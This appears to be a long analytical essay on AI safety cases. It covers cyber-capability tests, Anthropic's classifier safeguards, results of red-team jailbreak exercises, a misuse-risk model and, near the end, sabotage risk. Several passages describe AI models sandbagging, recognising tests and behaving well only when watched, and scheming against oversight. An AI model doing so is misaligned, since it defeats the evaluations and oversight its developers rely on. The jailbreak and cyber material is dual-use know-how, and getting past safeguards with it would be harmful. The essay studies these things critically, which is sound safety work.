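For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. An AI model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform like someone in a higher tier. The developer tests the AI model on at least the easiest risk models, since one that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

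The tests use "capture the flag" exercises as proxy tasks. Evaluators hide a string of characters in a practice system, and whoever breaks in can read it, so grading is automatic. The developer can choose to have people work on the exercises with the model's help, or to let the model work as an agent, alone or with hints from an evaluator. Goemans and colleagues want agents tested separately because an attacker who builds one may get further than an attacker who only chats with the model.

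### One branch with an example task

Goemans and colleagues work through a risk model in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The next tier of attacker up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

Suppose a developer prepares 40 exercises in finding security flaws. In one, the model receives the code of a mock website where a water company's engineers download maintenance reports. The site doesn't check file names properly, so a visitor who types a specially written name can read any file on the server. The model must identify the faulty lines. In a companion exercise, it must use the flaw to read a hidden file.

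The developer first has people try the exercises using only internet search. Data analysts solve 15% of them and apprentices solve 50%. An agent built on the model, with an evaluator helping when it gets stuck, then solves 12 of the 40, or 30%. If the exercises are a random sample of such problems, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent's true success rate is below about 44%. This is less than the apprentices' 50%, so the developer concludes that the model can't raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level. The conclusion depends on every step in the table:

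| Step | What the developer claims | Support | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | This is among the easiest ways to do serious harm | Research on attackers, advice from security agencies | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | Anyone able to do the real thing would solve at least half the exercises | Trials with people, expert opinion | The developer may have picked exercises its model does badly |
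| Test setting | The agent and its helper get as far as a real attacker would | Expert advice, outside review | Real attackers may have more time or a stronger motive |
| Result | The agent solved 12 of 40 because it lacks the skill | Logs, a second analysis | It failed for some other reason |

The argument also depends on the choice of baseline. Goemans and colleagues describe comparison with people who have only internet search, but their definitions give even the weakest attackers access to commercial AI models. If apprentices with today's AI tools solved 70% of the exercises, a new model that solved 65% would pass, even though it might turn an analyst into a capable attacker. The developer would have shown only that its model is no more dangerous than what people can already get.

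### What has to be true for the result to count

The list of risk models has to be complete, and Goemans and colleagues admit they don't know how a developer would establish this. Their measure of uplift also doesn't count the number of attacks. A model that lets an apprentice attack 1,000 companies instead of one greatly increases the harm without moving the apprentice up a tier.

The proxy tasks must be no harder than the real attack, or a model could fail them and still do the damage. AISI ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. A month later, a newer checkpoint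 (saved version) of the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Elicitation has to be strong enough to bring out an ability that exists. Suppose testers start with even odds that the model has a dangerous ability, and their methods would miss a real one one time in five. If they then find no sign of it, the chance that the ability is absent rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If their methods would miss it only one time in 50, the chance rises to 98%.

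To account for sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best known methods. Testers would give the model tools, fine-tune it and keep improving the setup on practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work adds little. They should also watch public leaderboards for techniques others have found. Even so, a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of security flaws that the testers have never seen.

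The computing budget alone can make a large difference to test results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests limited to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI sets the limit low so that it can compare models over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth without it. A developer that reported only the capped result for the sixth task would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to do it.

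The argument also assumes that the model isn't sandbagging, or failing on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely for the models of the time. Like Clymer and colleagues, they rely mainly on fine-tuning to expose it. They argue that a model could resist such training only after a sudden jump in ability, which the developer might notice by comparing the model with earlier ones in the same family. But fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons, for example when the worked examples used in training show a method that doesn't suit the model.

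They add that sandbagging matters less in a case that covers only misuse by people. This seems to understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test and fails it on purpose might still help a user later.

Finally, the developer needs a margin for tools and training methods that people invent after release. In the example, new software that improved the agent's success rate by half would take it from 30% to 45%, just under the apprentices' score. Software that doubled it would take it to 60%. To allow for a doubling, the developer has to set its limit at 25%, and the example model would fail.

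### Why a confidence figure is hard to justify

Each of these assumptions may seem likely on its own, but the argument needs all of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to estimate how much confidence this leaves in a small fragment of a cyber case. The fragment has seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each of them.

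If the doubts are independent, the confidence levels multiply, so 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components gives about 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Adding the doubts gives much the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. With 90% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment is only 48%. A complete safety case has far more than seven components, and with 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence to reach 95% overall.

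It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a claim about elicitation. Starting from even odds that the model has the ability, testers would need methods that miss a real ability only about once in 140 times, and they would need a way to know the miss rate was that low.

Barrett and colleagues note that their calculation assumes the components are independent and all necessary. A developer with two separate arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence than the calculation gives. But two arguments about the same model will often rely on the same testers and elicitation methods, so they may be no more independent than the three checks on the Nimrod safety case.

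The component figures are also partly guesswork. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as an expert panel to make the figures easier to reproduce. This may make the estimates more consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. They also cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and recommend using them for comparison. A developer can reasonably use such estimates to decide which doubt to investigate next, but a board shouldn't approve a model on the basis of a 95% total.

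### The claim about novel attacks

For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues place the three kinds of evidence (monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency procedure) directly under the claim that the model poses no risk. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

CAE diagrams can place evidence directly under a claim that is specific enough, but "no risk of novel cyberattacks" is far too broad. A successful drill shows that the developer can switch the model off. To show that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, the developer also has to argue that it would notice a new kind of attack in time, and that attackers couldn't do too much damage before the shutdown. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may happen faster than the developer can respond and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, but they leave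 both defeaters unanswered.

A year before Feakins and colleagues published their objection, Barrett and colleagues had sketched some of the missing steps. In their hypothetical version, the developer claims that it can detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that an AI-enabled attack would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no earlier novel attack had caused more than that in the seven days after its detection. Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument, but writing it down makes it easy for a reviewer to ask why past attacks by people should predict future attacks with AI.

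Feakins and colleagues are right, and the gap matters in practice. This half of the template isn't really an inability argument, because it depends on how the developer responds after something has gone wrong. So it needs the same kind of evidence as a safeguards argument, including realistic drills.

### How the inability claim expired

According to AISI, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

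Each of those exercises tests one skill, whereas a real attack strings many steps together. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported these results in 2026:

| Range | Model | Month of report | Complete attacks |
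|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None (average of 16 of 32 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
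| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't finish, makes a real improvement more likely.

These tests didn't measure uplift directly, because the models worked alone. The models also started with access to the network, and The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

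But Goemans and colleagues claim that the model gives no uplift in any realistic setting, and their possible targets include poorly protected ones. If a model can do 20 hours of expert work by itself, a data analyst who gets it into a small company's network no longer needs an apprentice's skills. The developer's argument starts with the easiest attack and extends to harder ones, so the whole claim fails if the model can carry out the easiest one. The claim was already doubtful for Opus 4.6, because a model that completes half the steps could be very useful to someone who can do some of the others.

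Test results contradict the claim that models can't break into a hardened network, which a developer might otherwise have used to argue inability. AISI built its Zero Energy test with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* notes that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

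AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. This is the right test for an inability argument, since the developer claims that the model is harmless without them. Other conditions made the attack easier. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, no security team responded to the attack, and a network error let the models reach protected systems from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

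The low cost is also worrying. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues gave their data analyst would pay for nearly six runs. The analyst would still have to get around the safeguards and gain access to a network, but these barriers to misuse don't show that the model is incapable.

### Where inability arguments still work

Developers can still argue inability for weaker models if they claim only what the tests support. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, which is reasonable evidence that it couldn't break into that network under those conditions. These failures aren't evidence that the model is harmless, and OpenAI had rated its cyber risk "High".

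Narrower inability claims can also hold for the strongest models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. A developer could use the "Elite" result to support a claim that the model cannot carry out the most difficult attacks, but would need a safeguards argument for less difficult ones.

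If a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to do serious cyber harm, its inability claims about other harms are unaffected. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that sets a separate limit for each dangerous ability, though they don't claim that such a case would be sound or sufficient. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause one harm and that safeguards prevent another, as long as it tests each ability separately.

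All of these claims need an expiry condition, and a date alone isn't enough. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A developer whose models were three doublings short of a dangerous level would have expected them to reach it in 24 months under the first estimate, but in about 14 under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

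A developer could instead write that its inability case lapses as soon as any of these things happens:

- Six months pass without new tests.
- The developer trains the model further or releases a new checkpoint.
- Users get tools, or a computing budget per task, beyond what the testers gave the model.
- Anyone, inside or outside the company, gets a score above a limit set in advance, with room below the dangerous level.
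- Investigators find that someone used the model for an attack the case said it couldn't support.

Six months is only an example, and a developer with a thin margin should choose a shorter period. The case should also state what happens when it lapses. Companies are reluctant to withdraw a product, so permission to deploy should end by default unless a reviewer has accepted new tests or a safeguards argument. The developer therefore has to build and test its safeguards while the inability claim still holds.

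An expiry condition is of little use once a developer has published the weights, so the developer has to argue that the model will remain incapable with whatever tools and training people later add. That requires a much wider margin than a six-month case for a model on the developer's own servers. In July 2026, AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the best models by only four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027.

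## Claude Opus 4: arguing that safeguards will stop weapons misuse

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its best model would significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon, so it needed a safeguards argument. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before, and published its reasons for thinking they would work.

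The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to strengthen protections as models become more capable. A model crosses the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, if it can "significantly assist" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Why Anthropic didn't wait for a firm answer

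Anthropic had judged its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, though it hadn't determined that it did.

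According to Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy requires the higher level of protection unless Anthropic has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least regarding what the model can do. Anthropic also wanted to practise running the protections before it was sure it needed them, and kept the option of removing them if later tests showed the model did not need them. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections.

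This seems sensible. Capability tests take longer to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, so a company that insists on a firm answer has to delay the release or risk releasing the model with too little protection. But acting early settled only which standard applied to Opus 4, and Anthropic still had to argue that its safeguards met it.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic keeps the details of its threat model secret to avoid encouraging attempts. The public outline, in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), describes people with some scientific training but no expertise, who work on a weapon for weeks or months. The work is difficult and often goes wrong, so they need detailed help with dozens of questions.

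Such people need a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's answers clear and accurate, because they can't spot mistakes themselves. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making such jailbreaks rare, and didn't try to stop the model from revealing single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a short conversation, or who takes a route to a weapon that it hasn't focused on. It considers both less likely, with some uncertainty.

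The policy requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It considered stricter readings and rejected them as disproportionate. Anthropic's reading is defensible, but it sets a standard that is hard to fail, because almost any working filter is an obstacle.

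Anthropic committed to one rough number. It expects effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. Even at that rate, a 90-day project could include 9 to 18 such days, and an attacker could save up questions for them. Anthropic replies that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, and that if effective ones appeared more often than expected, it would probably notice and consider more burdensome measures.

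### The layers of protection

The first layer is the model's own training to refuse. The main addition under ASL-3 was "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that read what the user asks and what Claude writes, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to the threat. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

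Other layers help Anthropic find out when the classifiers have failed. Monitors that check conversations afterwards can be slower and more accurate, but they can't stop an answer. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It calculates that someone who needs 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the top reward.

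Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, the company trained on variations of the first half and measured the effect on the second. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another one or two, though deploying it can take days. These results are encouraging, but both halves came from the same testers, so the second may contain few ideas that weren't in the first.

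Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic vets their organisations and can exempt them from some of the blocking. Finally, it guards the model's weights against theft with more than 100 security controls.

### What the red teams found

Anthropic's evidence came from several kinds of test:

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invited trial | Anthropic invited 405 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |
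| Public challenge | Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | 339 got past the classifiers on the first question, and 4 answered all eight |
| Automated test | Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples | The classifiers blocked 99.7% |
| Uplift trial | 24 people without biology experience planned how to acquire a virus | Those using a jailbroken model did no better than those using only the internet |

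*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an invited trial in which a universal jailbreak had to draw out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the questions. Nobody managed this in 3,000 hours, which is impressive. But in the later public challenge, four people got the model to answer every question, which suggests that a result can depend heavily on who takes part.

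Those four people each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours for the last one. An automatic grader also told them how complete their answers were, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have. For the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice without it might not know whether an answer was good.

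Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers worse. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreak answers scored about 69% as high as an unguarded model's. But participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, which Anthropic concedes probably explains much of the gap. Its claim that the unguarded model scored "consistently much higher" is a little too strong, since the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher on one question.

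The uplift trial is better evidence on this point. Anthropic divided the 24 participants into three equal groups. One had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the others. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, despite getting an extra day after technical problems.

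The jailbreak therefore probably made the model's help worse. The jailbroken model may still have given some uplift over the internet that the test missed, since a comparison between groups of eight usually detects only large differences. Anthropic also tested only one jailbreak this way and warns against assuming that others degrade the model's help as much.

The bigger weakness is that Anthropic ran both large red-teaming exercises on earlier classifiers. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 targeted biological ones. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might make them easier to break. They blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked in bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system. Research on adaptive attacks implies that a high score on a fixed set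 of known attacks is weak evidence of protection against attackers who adapt their methods to the defence.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the successor system. This outside testing is valuable because none of these groups sells Claude.

### The cost to ordinary users

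A classifier that catches more dangerous requests will usually block more harmless ones too. Consider a hypothetical service that receives 10 million requests a day, ten of them dangerous. If its classifiers wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000, they stop about 10,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic expected wrong refusals to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and described the extra computing as "moderate". Wrong refusals can be much more common for biologists. When Anthropic retrained its classifiers in the test of rapid repairs, the share of harmless questions they blocked in one set of graduate-level biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought more harmless training examples would probably fix this.

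Complaints from users also pressure a developer to loosen its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on a later model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the new classifiers are simply more accurate, the change helps users without helping attackers. But the old red-team results can't show that this is the case, because the red team attacked a different set of rules.

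### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that an expert needs 50 hours to break a safeguard. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out steps for getting from test results to a decision. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, and plans how to keep assessing them after release. Finally, it argues that all of this is enough. Anthropic's report covers each step, but the requirement of "significant obstacles" is too loose to make the final argument easy to check.

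*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows the same plan for a hypothetical developer that sets a numerical limit on risk. The developer's three main claims are that the model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one identified route to a weapon, that the risk from that route stays below the limit as long as the safeguards and procedures remain in place, and that they will remain in place.

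Here, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer pays a red team to get the model to answer a representative list of dangerous requests, and records how many requests each tester gets answered over time. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this to the testers' time. The result is an estimate of how long the safeguards would delay an attacker.

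The developer then calculates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the harm from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for an attacker who spends *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* once for a world with the guarded model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm that the model adds, or more simply:

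attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Safeguards reduce this risk by using up the attacker's time. In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 10 attempts a year, each attacker gives up after 600 hours, and a success kills 1,000 people. Without the model, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. With an unguarded model, the chance is 0.2% after 100 hours of work and rises steadily to 1.2% after 600.

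Attackers ask one dangerous question for every five hours of work on the weapon. The red team needs 25 hours to get each question past the safeguards, so five hours of work takes 30 hours in total. An attacker with 600 hours can do only 100 hours of work, which gives a 0.2% chance of success. The model has raised the chance by 0.1 percentage points, and the expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year.

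If attackers are ten times faster than the red team, each question costs them only 2.5 hours. They now have 400 hours for the weapon, their chance of success is 0.8%, and the model adds 70 expected deaths a year:

| Attackers' speed at evading the safeguards | Hours left for the weapon | Chance of success | Expected deaths added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the red team | 100 | 0.2% | 10 |
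| Twice as fast | 171 | 0.34% | 24 |
| Ten times as fast | 400 | 0.8% | 70 |
| No safeguards to evade | 600 | 1.2% | 110 |

With a limit of 20 expected deaths a year, the developer would approve the model on the red team's figures. That would be wrong if attackers were only twice as fast as the red team. The developer therefore needs good evidence about how attackers compare with the red team, and a red-team exercise can't measure that.

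Clymer and colleagues try to make the comparison err on the side of caution. Their red team has to be more skilled on average than individual novices and at least as well resourced. Its members must be well paid for success and hold no shares in the company. They can also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market, as a novice might. This matters because once someone publishes a good universal jailbreak, the last row of the table applies to everyone who finds it.

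### How quickly the developer has to react

The developer in this example keeps the red team working after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, in an extreme case by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers needed time to use the model's help, so a one-month response was fast enough.

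With the invented numbers above, the margin is thinner. If the risk jumped to its unguarded level immediately, one month without safeguards would bring the year's expected deaths to about 18, just under the limit of 20, and two months would bring them to about 27. Responding within a month would still be far too slow for an attack that takes only days to prepare, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

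They also acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. For several claims, including that the test questions are representative, they list only "expert assessment" as evidence. They assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, although news of a capable model or a working jailbreak could encourage more people to try. Their evidence that the safeguards will remain in place is mostly the developer's own commitment to keep them.

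Anthropic chose not to make this kind of estimate for Opus 4, arguing that nobody can yet quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. That is true, but Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Their method is most useful for identifying which assumption could change the decision, which here is the attackers' speed. A result of 10 rather than 24 does not prove that a model is safe.

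### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons ratings

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating this kind of help as more than a possibility. Under the policy it had rewritten that year, it rated models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, covers giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, whose design would normally require extremely specialised experts.

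Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic therefore combines two kinds of argument for releasing it, relying on safeguards to stop amateurs making known weapons and on the model's lack of capability to rule out novel ones. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) notes that organisations whose biological research is hindered by the safeguards can apply to a verification programme.

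The argument about novel weapons rests largely on comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2, so any doubt about the rating of Mythos 5.1 also applies to Opus 5.5.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that the rating depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in one biology task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. If so, the model's score may understate its ability, which is the usual elicitation problem with an inability argument.

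Anthropic has also reworded the threshold, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new wording is easier to test against but appears harder to meet, since a model might greatly help a good team without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

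### Attackers the tests left out

Red team members agreed to report what they found, but someone selling jailbreaks has no reason to report them if buyers pay more than the $26,000 bounty. Anthropic accepts that a high black-market price would undermine the bounty, and says it will watch for one.

The argument's main reply is that the attackers of concern are amateurs, who are unlikely to outperform hundreds of skilled testers. This is reasonable for an attacker working alone. It is less convincing if an expert devises the attack and passes on the method, which is why smart card evaluators score devising an attack separately from repeating it. The public challenge suggests that repeating a jailbreak on new questions still takes hours, but the participants were skilled and had no written instructions for doing so.

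### Unprotected open-weight models

Classifiers on Anthropic's servers don't restrict models that other developers publish. If an open-weight model helps with weapons as well as Claude does, an attacker can download it and avoid Claude's safeguards. The safeguards would protect the public only until such a model appeared.

Even a delay of several months would be worthwhile if governments and laboratories used it to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, but mention that a developer might argue that these models could reduce harm overall, despite some misuse, by making society more resilient, for example by helping defenders fix security flaws. This argument would need separate evidence for biological weapons, where a defence might take much longer to build than a software repair.

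Open-weight models also affect the baseline in the risk calculation. If one of them raised an attacker's chance of success without Claude from 0.1% to 1.1% in the earlier example, expected deaths without Claude would rise from 10 to 110 a year. Releasing Claude with no safeguards would then add only 10 more, which is within the limit. Several developers could each pass this test while together making the world much more dangerous. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing Opus 4 with the tools that attackers had in 2023. That seems the better baseline, even if it can make a company responsible for preventing harm that its competitors would also make possible.

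### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided what the standard meant, ran most of the tests and concluded that it had met the standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of the Opus 4 release, points out that safety policies like Anthropic's are voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. Even an honest company in this position could give itself the benefit of the doubt, as critics who warn of confirmation bias in safety cases would expect.

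Outsiders can also find it hard to see why a developer chose particular safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, looked marginally better at virology than the related Mythos 5. He asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biology classifiers if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic attributed the difference to other weaknesses in Opus 5, such as wasting effort on checking its own work. That may be right, but only someone with access to the unpublished tests could say whether those weaknesses would matter to an attacker.

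Anthropic can reply that it publishes far more of its reasoning than it has to, and that outsiders do test its work. The published material lets readers see that the challenge questions were about chemical weapons, or that one jailbreak score beat the unguarded model's. But outside testers can vouch only for what they examined. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release for its effect on AI research, and said it wasn't verifying compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check the chemical and biological rating.

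They suggest that an independent assessor should see all the unpublished evidence, question Anthropic and publish a conclusion. Anthropic could then keep dangerous details secret without asking the public to trust its own account of the result. This would have been worth doing for Opus 4, because the rest of the case depends on its threat model, which is still mostly secret.

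## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports: when the model may be the adversary

Anthropic built the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 to stop people from misusing the model. In October 2025, the company published an argument about another possible adversary, the model itself. Anthropic uses the term "sabotage risk" for the chance that Opus 4 acts against its operators, for example by undermining safety research or planting flaws in the company's code, and so contributes to a later catastrophe.

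Tests are less informative about sabotage than about ordinary faults, because a model that was trying to undermine its developer would have reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

### Models that recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

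Researchers can also count how often a model remarks, unprompted, that a situation looks like a test. Anthropic did this with an automated auditor, an AI system that puts the model through invented scenarios. Opus 4 showed clear signs of knowing it was being tested in about 5% of these conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gives about 13% for a similar audit. Different scenarios may explain part of the rise. Both figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

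The 3,000 clean trials from the chatbot example ruled out failure rates above about 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of those tests and would have behaved well in them whatever its real tendencies, only about 300 trials count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 1%. If it recognised every scenario that offered a chance of sabotage, the trials would provide no evidence about sabotage.

Anthropic saw little change in Opus 4's behaviour when the model mentioned a test. That is slightly reassuring, but Anthropic concedes that it isn't clear what a deceptive model would do differently at those moments.

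### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

A model "schemes" if it covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) proposes three arguments a developer can make that scheming won't cause harm: the model is unable to scheme, it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or the safeguards around it would hold even if it tried to subvert them. Evidence that the model shares its developer's aims can support any of these. Balesni and colleagues warn that many of the assumptions behind these arguments have not yet been confidently met.

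Google DeepMind argues that its models are unable to scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues describe five tests of a model's ability to reason about oversight and avoid it, and eleven tests of how well it understands itself and its surroundings. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested reached a worrying level of these abilities.

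This argument doesn't require the developer to know what the model wants. Sandbagging is also a little less able to undermine it than other inability arguments, because a model has to recognise a test before it can fail on purpose, and that takes some of the skills being tested. But the argument stops holding as models improve, as the cyber inability argument did. Evaluation awareness is a form of situational awareness, so the argument weakens as a developer's models recognise tests more often.

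### The three claims about Opus 4

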